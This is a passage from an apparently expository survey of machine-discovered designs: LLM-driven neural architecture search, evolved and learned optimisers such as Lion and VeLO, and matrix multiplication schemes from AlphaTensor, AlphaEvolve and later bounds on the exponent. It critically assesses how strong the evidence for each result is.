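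*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, in which one LLM component proposes a design and writes the code, using past results and about 150 notes on roughly 100 research papers. A second trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the outcome. Each design's score averages the improvement in training loss over DeltaNet (a human-designed network), the improvement on benchmarks, and an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

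The system trained 1,773 small networks with 20 million weights each, and 1,350 of them outperformed DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed network in the comparison. Xu and colleagues present this as a move from automated optimisation to automated innovation.

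The results support a weaker claim than "state of the art", which refers to the paper's own comparison at 340 million weights. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same counts, describes the 105 designs only as having surpassed DeltaNet, and about three quarters of the small candidates had also done so. The best design's gain is nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are under one point. A single test can change these averages substantially. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, averaged 0.58 points below DeltaNet, and one set of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 of that difference. The results table gives one score per model with no measure of spread, so readers cannot tell how much a second training run would change the ranking.

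The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, and by 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are not overfitting. The gain did carry over, but it shrank by more than half, which is consistent with partial overfitting. The LLM judge is another weakness. Its influence grew late in the search as the measured parts of the score levelled off, and a rating for elegance does not measure how well a network works.

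It is also unclear how original the designs are. Xu and colleagues used an LLM to classify the ideas, and it traced 51.7% of them to the human literature. The strongest designs all use gates or routers to combine several paths. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) that LLMs tend to repeat a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In their system, a conventional algorithm that favours diversity chooses the broad change and the LLM only fills in the details.

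A search from October 2026 needed far fewer attempts. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that AI agents evaluated 63 candidates and arrived at Context-First DeltaNet. Its predecessor stores information in a matrix, whose output depends on the query. The new design adds a vector that supplies the same context to every query. Each prediction error updates the vector first, and the matrix then learns the remaining error. The researchers report that the design outperformed the human-designed architectures it was compared with and remained effective at about 1.3 billion weights. A specialist can understand this change and try it in another network, which is harder with a design that combines many gated paths.

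*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) instead uses the LLM to design the search space, which earlier tests had shown to matter more than the search. The LLM first develops one good network, and the system then divides it into slots with several alternatives for each. A conventional method, such as regularised evolution, searches the combinations.

Judging networks after brief training remains a problem. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) used a small LLM with 7 billion weights to choose layer widths. Only 20 of its 220 candidates were valid networks. The best accuracy rose from 25.0% to 31.1%, but this was measured after a single pass through the training data. Li and Talwalkar saw rankings reverse even after 100 passes, so the gain is weak evidence that the new widths would be more accurate after full training.

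### What the plan of a network settles

Anyone can check an architecture's wiring, its size and how much computation it needs without training it. For example, a layer of 64 filters, each 3 by 3, that follows another 64-filter layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 filter weights. Applying it at every position of a 32-by-32 image takes about 38 million multiplications. Checking the architecture's accuracy requires training it, but others can repeat the training if they have the code, the data and the training procedure.

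The wiring also determines a few facts about a network's behaviour. If no path leads from later words in a text to the calculations for earlier ones, the later words cannot affect those calculations, whatever the network's weights are. A language model that has access to the next word will predict it easily and get a misleadingly good score, so Xu and colleagues checked for this by changing later words and confirming that the internal values for earlier words stayed the same.

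The wiring doesn't determine most other behaviour. The cells of AmoebaNet-A sort photographs into ten categories after training on CIFAR-10 and into a thousand after training on ImageNet. A language model's architecture doesn't determine whether the trained model will give accurate medical advice or refuse to help with a crime. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice each, with the same data and recipe but different random seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. Two networks with the same accuracy can also make mistakes on different images. People have to test a particular trained network, or prove something about its weights, to find out how it will behave.

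## Learning rules found by search, from 2017

A learning rule is the procedure that changes a network's weights in response to data. The simplest one, plain gradient descent, uses each weight's gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to that weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In plain gradient descent, a gradient of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01 lower the weight by 0.003. Most practitioners use a more elaborate hand-designed rule called Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their typical size. AdamW, a variant also designed by people, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

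Some searches for new learning rules return a formula or short program that people can read and analyse. Others return a second neural network that takes in gradients or rewards and outputs updates to the network being trained, so the rule exists only as the second network's weights. In 2017 Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google searched for formulas by combining ingredients such as the gradient and its running average, and found two rules, PowerSign and AddSign. Chen, Liang and colleagues later trained a small image classifier with each rule in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). It reached about 77.4% accuracy with either one, compared with 78.9% with AdamW.

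### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for whole learning algorithms, including both the model and the rule that trains it. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. Predict receives an example, and the evaluator then reads the number in a fixed memory slot as the prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error.

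This structure doesn't require a program to have weights, layers or gradients. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and deliberately left out derivatives. In the main experiments, every program started empty. Evolution with an age limit, the method behind AmoebaNet, then inserted, removed and altered instructions.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found only one program in ten million that beat a standard hand-designed method. Evolution did clearly better than random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. In many architecture studies, by contrast, random candidates had done nearly as well as the search.

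The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients by working backwards from a network's output. Real and colleagues generated data from two-layer "teacher" networks with random weights. They made this search easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and fixing the length of each function. When they scored programs on a single teacher, evolution produced a program with the teacher's weights written into it. With 100 teachers this no longer worked, and evolution produced code that learned the weights from the data.

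The evolved code computes the error, scales it by a learning rate, passes it back through the second layer and adjusts both layers. One line only approximates the correct change to a second-layer weight, which depends on how strongly the unit feeding it was active. The code replaces that strength with 1 for any active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

A search with far more operations and fewer restrictions looked for programs that could learn to distinguish between pairs of image categories from CIFAR-10. After Real and colleagues tuned its constants, the best program classified 84.06% of the test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network that they had tuned with the same total computation. The program couldn't compete with modern image classifiers because the search space couldn't express convolutions. It added noise to its inputs, scaled each gradient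 to a fixed length, and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from every training step. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

The programs consisted of simple instructions but took considerable work to understand. Real and colleagues first removed instructions that had no effect. They then looked for patterns that appeared in several independent runs and tested them by deleting them or inserting them into simpler programs. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that added noise inside the network, while none of 30 did so with 800 examples, which suggests that the noise helps when data are scarce. On a task with all ten categories, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, compared with none of the 30 control runs. The researchers don't know why the search favored this method.

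Some constants were also hard to find in the evolved programs. A program might multiply a vector by itself because the result happened to be a good learning rate on the search tasks, although it would be a bad one elsewhere. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with a tunable number.

### Lion: from 21 statements to six

Chen, Liang and colleagues, including several of the AutoML-Zero researchers, searched only for the learning rule. Each candidate took the weights, the gradients, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returned the change to each weight. It could use 45 mathematical functions. Random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW, so the group again used evolution, starting with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW.

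The system scored a program by training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Before running a program, the system checked it for errors and looked for an earlier program that did the same calculation. As a result, it tested only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each run. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days.

Chen and colleagues scored programs on small models, but the models they wanted to train needed over 10,000 times as much compute. In many runs, programs kept improving on the small models while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. The group therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

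The raw program behind Lion had 21 statements. An automatic step removed those that didn't affect the result, leaving 12, and people reduced these to six. Some of their changes were exact. For example, three statements divided a number by the square root of its square, which gives the number's sign. Other changes, such as dropping an arcsine and a step that limited large gradients, were based on experiments in which quality didn't fall without them.

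People also merged two averaging steps, with constants of 0.9 and roughly 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.99. The unrounded constants in the raw program, 0.9 and 1.109, would have given about 0.998, which makes the average respond much more slowly. Lion is thus an edited version of what the search found, and the evidence for it comes from tests done after the editing.

For each weight w, Lion stores one number m, the momentum, which is a running average of past gradients. With gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step consists of

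c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The table below shows one step for two weights, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| w before | 0.5 | −2 |
| m before | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| g | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012 | 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49 |
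| sign(c) + λw | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| w after | 0.5005 | −1.999 |
| m after | 0.0168 | 0.499 |

Weight A shows why Lion blends the gradient and the momentum in two different proportions. The weight's momentum is positive, but the latest gradient is negative and large enough to make c negative, so the weight rises. The stored momentum changes more slowly and stays positive, so a step based on its sign would have lowered the weight. When Chen and colleagues tried versions with a single average, accuracy on a small image classifier fell from 79.5% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's.

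Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which stores two numbers for each weight. It raised the accuracy of a mid-sized image classifier from 75.5% to 77.4%, and AdamW needed 2.3 times as many steps to bring an image generator to the same final quality. The results for language were weaker. With models of up to 731 million weights on two small text collections, Lion reached a given error up to twice as fast. With models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger collection, those trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, though they scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests. According to the paper, Lion probably has no advantage when each step uses fewer than 64 examples.

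### A proof that came later

Lion came out of an evolutionary search rather than a mathematical derivation, so nobody could initially say what problem it solved or whether it would reliably settle on an answer. In October 2023, eight months after its publication, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion with weight decay works on a problem with a limit on the size of every weight:

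minimise the loss f(w), subject to −1/λ ≤ w ≤ 1/λ for each weight w

Weight B in the table shows where the limit comes from. With λ = 1 the limit is 1, and the weight starts at −2. The sign term pushes it further out by 0.001, but weight decay pulls it back by 0.002. Whenever a weight's magnitude is above 1/λ, the decay term's magnitude is above 1 and outweighs the sign term, whatever the gradient is. Each step multiplies the distance beyond the limit by at most 1 − ηλ, here reducing it from 1 to 0.999.

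The harder part was to show that Lion makes progress on the loss once the weights are within the limit. The loss itself can rise for a while, because momentum sometimes carries the weights in the wrong direction. The proof therefore uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can never increase as the process runs:

H = f(w) + k × sum over all weights of (|m| − λwm)

Here k is a non-negative constant. Within the limit, λw lies between −1 and 1, so each term in the sum is zero or more, and H is never less than the loss. Setting all the momentum to zero makes H equal to the loss, so minimising H also minimises the loss within the limit. The researchers found H by working backwards from inequalities they wanted to hold, with some guesswork. The main proof treats training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps, and a further analysis covers steps of ordinary size.

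Experiments can test the theory's predictions. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 10, all the weights were within the predicted limit of 0.1 after about 200 steps. The theory also explains how to choose λ, since a small value leaves the best weights within the limit and affects only training speed, while a large one excludes them and raises the final loss. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss began to rise once λ passed 0.56.

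Other researchers have since extended the result. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that if weight decay is small enough, the weights never reach the limit, and Lion then approaches a point of zero gradient at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent on random batches of data. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) shows that this rate is the best possible under standard assumptions. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), a similar analysis suggests that AdamW solves the same problem, with the same limit on the weights, but this can't be proved the same way because AdamW has no known Lyapunov function. In this respect, people can now prove more about Lion, which was found by search, than about AdamW, the human-designed rule the search started from.

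*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies the theory used for Lion to Muon, a rule that people designed, and finds a limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. *LionMuon* (2026) uses the same approach to analyse a rule that switches between Lion steps and Muon steps.

None of this explains why networks trained with Lion are often more accurate on new images. Chen, Liang and colleagues suspected that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. In one experiment, the network trained with Lion had a higher training error than the one trained with AdamW and was more accurate on new images, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

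### VeLO: a network that trains networks

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the update formula with a neural network. For each weight in the model being trained, a tiny network with two layers of four units computes the change from the weight's value and information about its recent gradients. Each block of weights, such as one layer, has a larger network that sets the weights of the tiny networks, using averages over the block, the current training loss and the fraction of training completed. The larger networks also exchange a shared signal.

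To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues made random changes to its weights, used each altered version to train a model from start to finish, and moved VeLO's weights towards the changes that gave a lower final loss. They repeated this on a wide range of small tasks with different kinds of models and data. The process took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Lion's search used about 100 TPU-months, though on an older type of chip.

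On a benchmark of 83 tasks, VeLO needed fewer training steps than Adam on every task, even though Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's learning rate for each one and hadn't tuned VeLO. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. However, they built the benchmark themselves, from models that a single chip could train in under an hour, and it resembled the tasks on which they had trained VeLO. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation on a different benchmark, reports that VeLO was no faster than competing rules at reducing the training loss, and that users must tell it in advance how many steps the training will last.

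Metz and colleagues could explain why they gave VeLO each of its inputs. For example, the fraction of training completed lets it learn to take smaller steps towards the end. They also report that the loss sometimes stops falling partway through training, or even rises, which they attribute to having scored VeLO only on the final loss. This makes VeLO harder to supervise than a standard rule, because an engineer who sees the loss rising can't easily tell whether training has failed. VeLO also has no short formula from which someone could derive a limit like Lion's.

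### A reinforcement learning rule from many agents

A reinforcement learning agent uses its rewards to adjust its policy, which is the probability it gives each action in each situation. Most hand-designed rules also have the agent predict its future reward and specify how errors in that prediction should change the weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in 2020, used a search to determine both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. The search used only simple tasks, but agents using the resulting rule also learned to play Atari games.

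*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale. Each agent outputs a policy and several sets of numbers, called predictions, whose meaning is not specified in advance. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including these outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It outputs targets for the policy and predictions, and the agent adjusts its weights to move its outputs closer to them. A population of agents learns this way in many games at once. Gradient descent then changes the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward after their updates.

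The version trained on 57 Atari video games is called Disco57. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the work, gives its score as 13.86, where 1 represents a human player, averaged over the middle half of the results. According to the paper's abstract, the rule outperformed all existing ones on the Atari benchmark. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is better evidence that the rule is general because the search had not used them. A version trained on 103 environments was even stronger.

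Oh and colleagues found that the unspecified predictions had come to contain information about events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent will be between actions. This shows what information the rule uses, but it is not enough to predict what targets the meta-network will set in an untested situation.

### Turning a learned function into a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained a network to act as part of a learning rule, then replaced the network with a formula. They started from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning rule. PPO uses the advantage A, which measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average, and the ratio r, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one. For example, r = 2 means the action has become twice as likely. PPO makes good actions more likely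 and bad ones less likely, but does not reward moving r outside a narrow band around 1.

PPO belongs to a family of rules that maximise the expected advantage minus a penalty called the drift. Researchers had already proved that any rule in this family improves the policy at every step and eventually reaches the best one, provided the penalty is never negative and both the penalty and its slope are zero at r = 1. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the penalty, and designed it to always meet these conditions. The guarantee therefore comes from the search space, and PPO has it too. The guarantee assumes exact calculations, which real training with neural networks only approximates.

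The researchers trained the penalty network on a single simulated robot, a four-legged "ant", for two days on four GPUs. The network takes only r and A as inputs, so they could plot its behaviour on a flat map. Two features stood out and recurred in networks trained on other robots. The penalty made the agent increasingly cautious about actions that seemed very good, and it stopped the agent from abandoning actions that seemed bad. They reproduced both features with a formula:

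penalty = max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)A, if A is zero or positive

penalty = max(0, y − 0.6 tanh(y/0.6)), with y = A log r, if A is negative

For a good action that becomes more likely, subtracting the penalty from the gain x leaves 2 tanh(x/2). Because tanh rises smoothly and levels off at 1, this can never exceed 2, so raising the probability further adds less and less. For a bad action with A = −1, the rule lowers the probability until r is about 0.56. Below that, the penalty grows fast enough to push r back up, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally.

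The formula performed about as well as the network it replaced, and it had an explanation that the network lacked. Both beat PPO in most of the simulated robot tasks without new tuning, and both kept the agent's choices more varied during training. The formula isn't an exact translation of the network, because it leaves out sharp spikes in the network's behaviour near r = 1. Lu and colleagues regard these spikes as accidents of how the network represents the function, and adding them back didn't improve performance.

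This worked partly because the network had only two inputs and a narrow task. Nobody could plot VeLO or the Disco57 meta-network on a single map. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found a severe lack of comparisons between methods, so there is little evidence on which approach is generally best.

### Agents that edit training code

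Researchers have also let LLM agents search over training code. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent edits the file that defines a language model and its training. The agent trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures its error on text held back from training. It keeps the edit if the error falls, undoes it otherwise, and then tries another. The agent can change the learning rule, the architecture and any setting, and a person can read each accepted edit because it is ordinary code.

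Karpathy reported that an agent found around 20 changes that improved a 12-layer model in about two days, and that they also improved a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. Many of them corrected settings, such as the constants in AdamW, and didn't introduce a new learning rule.

This is evidence of transfer, but only over a modest increase in size. A five-minute test favours changes that speed up early learning, which may not help in a run lasting weeks. Repeatedly keeping whatever scores best on the same text can also select lucky results. Edits that make the code faster without changing what it computes, such as AlphaEvolve's improvements to the training of Google's Gemini models, carry less of this risk.

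*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of learning rules for language models, concludes that rules found on small models need especially careful testing across sizes and training setups. Lion's history supports this. Its designers tested candidates on tasks up to 100 times larger than those used in the search, but Lion's advantage in predicting text still disappeared in their largest language experiments.

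## Matrix multiplication: discoveries that anyone can check, 2022 to 2026

A new way of multiplying matrices is much easier to judge than a new learning rule, which people have to test by training networks. A multiplication method is a finite list of coefficients, and people only have to check whether the coefficients satisfy certain equations.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. For two n×n matrices, this method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. That is 8 multiplications for 2×2 matrices and 64 for 4×4.

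### Seven products instead of eight

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second (e, f) and (g, h). The seven products are

p1 = (a + d)(e + h)

p2 = (c + d)e

p3 = a(f − h)

p4 = d(g − e)

p5 = (a + b)h

p6 = (c − a)(e + f)

p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top left entry of the result should be ae + bg, and Strassen's formula for it is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7. Expanding the four terms gives

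(ae + ah + de + dh) + (dg − de) − (ah + bh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh)

Everything cancels except ae + bg. The same kind of expansion confirms the other entries, which are p3 + p5, p2 + p4 and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6.

The scheme uses one fewer multiplication than the ordinary method, but 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. It still reduces the total work for large matrices because a, b and the other entries can themselves be matrices. A computer can split each large matrix into four blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and multiply each pair of blocks in the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8, so the number of operations grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81. Applying the scheme twice in this way multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

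### From a scheme to a list of equations

Three lists of coefficients describe each product. For p7, the list u = (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the coefficients of a, b, c and d, and v = (0, 0, 1, 1) gives those of e, f, g and h. The list w = (1, 0, 0, 0) means that p7 is added only to the top left entry of the result.

A three-dimensional table T, called a tensor, describes the task itself. Its cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the i-th entry of the first matrix times the j-th entry of the second belongs in the k-th entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices T has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them contain a 1. A product with lists u, v and w adds u_i × v_j × w_k to each cell, and a table of this form is called a rank-one tensor. A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to T:

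sum over all products of u_i × v_j × w_k = T_ijk, for every i, j and k

For example, dh doesn't belong in the top left entry, so that cell must be 0. In Strassen's scheme, p1 contributes 1, p7 contributes −1 and the other products contribute nothing.

For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. The check covers every pair of matrices the scheme could receive, because it compares coefficients rather than sample results. It doesn't show that a scheme with fewer products is impossible. That takes a separate proof, like the one mathematicians found in the early 1970s that 2×2 matrices need at least seven products.

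### AlphaTensor's game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, described in *Nature* in October 2022, searched for schemes by playing a single-player game. The game starts with the table T. In each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w and subtracts their rank-one tensor from the table. The player wins by reaching a table of zeros, and the moves then form a correct scheme. The player loses one point per move, so shorter schemes score higher. A player who runs out of moves loses further points, based on an estimate of how many more moves the remaining table would need.

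The game is hard partly because a good move can increase the number of non-zero cells. The ordinary method for 2×2 matrices takes eight moves, each of which removes one of the eight 1s. Strassen's scheme takes seven, but its first move raises the number of non-zero cells from 8 to 10 or 12, depending on which product the player subtracts first. A player that always cleared as many cells as possible would never find it. There are also far too many moves to try them all. For 4×4 matrices, there are about 280 trillion possible first moves even if every coefficient is 0 or 1.

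AlphaTensor used the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated how many more were needed, and a search looked several moves ahead. The network learned from its own games and from artificial puzzles, which DeepMind made by adding up random rank-one tensors so that each puzzle had a known solution.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme with 47 products for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous best was Strassen's 49. In this arithmetic, each of the 4,096 sums only has to be odd where T contains a 1 and even where it contains a 0. A sum of 2 therefore counts as 0, and the scheme does not work for ordinary numbers. For those, AlphaTensor found nothing better than 49 at this size, but it did improve some other sizes. For example, it reduced the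 count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one from 80 to 76.

AlphaTensor also multiplied 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 products, two fewer than before. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, had reduced this to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and transformed it until one product could be removed. In later work they described a search based on "flips", which change two products that share a list. Writing (u, v, w) for a product's rank-one tensor, a flip is

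(u, v, w) + (u, v′, w′) = (u, v + v′, w) + (u, v′, w′ − w)

Both sides are always equal, so a flip never makes a correct scheme incorrect. After enough flips, two products may share two lists, and those products can then be merged into one. Kauers and Moosbauer could therefore improve AlphaTensor's scheme without knowing how its network had found the scheme or why it worked.

### The 48-product scheme and its rivals

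In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a scheme with 48 products for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that adjusts the coefficients numerically to bring the total error close to zero. The coefficients then had to be rounded to whole and half numbers that satisfy the equations exactly, because some sets of coefficients can bring the error as close to zero as one likes without ever reaching it. Outside programmers expanded the published formula symbolically and confirmed it.

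The announcement presented the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years, but the "setting" matters. Numbers commute, meaning that xy = yx, and schemes that rely on this were already using 48 products or fewer. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of a 4×4 product contains two such pairs, so the 16 entries need 32 combined products. The corrections a₁a₂ depend only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so they add 8 products for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

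These schemes fail when the entries are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* excludes commuting entries from its search space so that any scheme it finds will work for matrices of any size. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't need commuting entries, and applying it repeatedly to blocks lowers the growth rate from n^2.807 to n^2.792.

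The other qualification is that AlphaEvolve's coefficients include the imaginary unit i, so multiplying even real matrices involves products of complex numbers, each of which takes at least three real multiplications. A single pair of real 4×4 matrices therefore takes at least 144, far more than the 64 of the ordinary method. Certain changes of coordinates turn any correct scheme into another correct one, and in June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a change that removes i and leaves only rational coefficients.

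| Method for 4×4 matrices | Products | Arithmetic | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any | Yes |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd | 48 | Commuting entries | No |
| Waksman | 46 | Commuting entries that can be halved | No |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Any in which one can divide by 2 | Yes |

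Checking the 4,096 equations confirms that 48 products work but doesn't explain why. Dumas and his co-authors could make the scheme more useful because they understood the symmetries of matrix multiplication in general, which mathematicians had worked out long before AlphaEvolve.

### Speed and rounding errors

A scheme with fewer multiplications is not necessarily faster, because additions and moving data in memory also take time, and manufacturers have designed chips and software around the ordinary method. In a separate experiment, DeepMind added the measured running time on a particular chip to AlphaTensor's reward. It reported schemes that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than commonly used algorithms on the same hardware. The evidence for this speedup is a timing, so anyone using a different chip would have to measure it again.

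Schemes like Strassen's can also magnify rounding errors. Suppose a computer keeps six significant digits, and a = 1, b = 0, f = 1.23456 and h = 1,000,000. The top right entry of the product should be af + bh = 1.23456, which the ordinary method gives exactly. Strassen's scheme computes p3 + p5. The exact value of p3 is −999,998.76544, which the computer rounds to −999,999, and p5 is 1,000,000. The computed sum is therefore 1, which is 19% too low. The equations guarantee the right answer only in exact arithmetic, so engineers have to analyse rounding separately.

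### A bound tuned by an optimiser

Researchers also ask how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow as n × n matrices become very large. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can approach. Strassen's scheme shows that ω is at most 2.81, and it can't be below 2 because the result has n² entries.

For about forty years, every improvement in the upper bound used an indirect technique called the laser method. In August 2026 it produced a bound of 2.371177, described by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The method starts with a large tensor that has a known cost and extracts many separate matrix multiplications from it. If the whole tensor is cheap, the multiplications inside it must be cheap too:

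number of multiplications × (matrix size)^ω ≤ cost

Let E, M and C be the base-2 logarithms of the number, the size and the cost. The inequality becomes E + Mω ≤ C, so

ω ≤ (C − E) / M

Strassen's scheme is the simplest case. It multiplies one pair of 2 × 2 matrices using 7 scalar multiplications, so E = 0, M = 1 and C = log₂ 7, which gives 2.807 again. In the 2026 work, C is 8 × log₂ 7, or about 22.46. E and M describe what the method can extract in the limit of many copies of the tensor. They depend on many parameters, most of which are probabilities that determine how to split the tensor into smaller pieces.

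A theorem by Josh Alman and colleagues guarantees that any parameters that meet the stated constraints give a true upper bound, although badly chosen parameters give a weak one. Readers can therefore trust the bound without understanding how the optimiser chose the parameters.

Dupont and colleagues used this freedom to split the tensor one level further than before, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. They adjusted the parameters by gradient descent, using softmax to set the probabilities, as in DARTS. This lowered the previous bound of 2.371339 by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimisation program. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU and was scored by the bound it reached. New versions could start from the best parameters their parent had found. This brought the total improvement to about 0.000162.

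An improvement that small could come from rounding errors, so the researchers certified the final parameters in a separate step. They rounded the parameters to fractions and recalculated everything in exact arithmetic. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, always choosing the side that made the constraint harder to satisfy.

One quantity, the largest entropy among all probability distributions that share certain totals, has no formula. Entropy measures how evenly spread a distribution is. The researchers supplied a certificate for this maximum, made up of a distribution y with the right totals and some extra numbers. If the logarithms of y's probabilities match sums of these numbers to within an error ε, a short proof shows that the true maximum is at most the entropy of y plus 2ε. Using this slightly larger value can only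 weaken the final bound.

Anyone with the parameters and the checking code could repeat this, but both were due to be released after the paper. On October 6, Zadeh (2026) lowered the bound to 2.37115924 in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* and published the complete solution with a checking program that needs only standard Python.

These numbers offer very little insight. Ignoring constant factors, the August improvement would save about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows. Dupont and colleagues thought a larger improvement would probably need new mathematical ideas.

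### An exponent of exactly 9/4

In early October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. The proof was part of a large collection of results from an unreleased internal model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model wrote a mathematical argument, so there were no tuned parameters to check.

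The 13-page proof also gave no scheme to check. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the collection, the proof is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". It shows that fast methods must exist without writing one down. Other researchers soon gave explicit algorithms, Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* and Pass (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the bound to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) did the same with a different main tool in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

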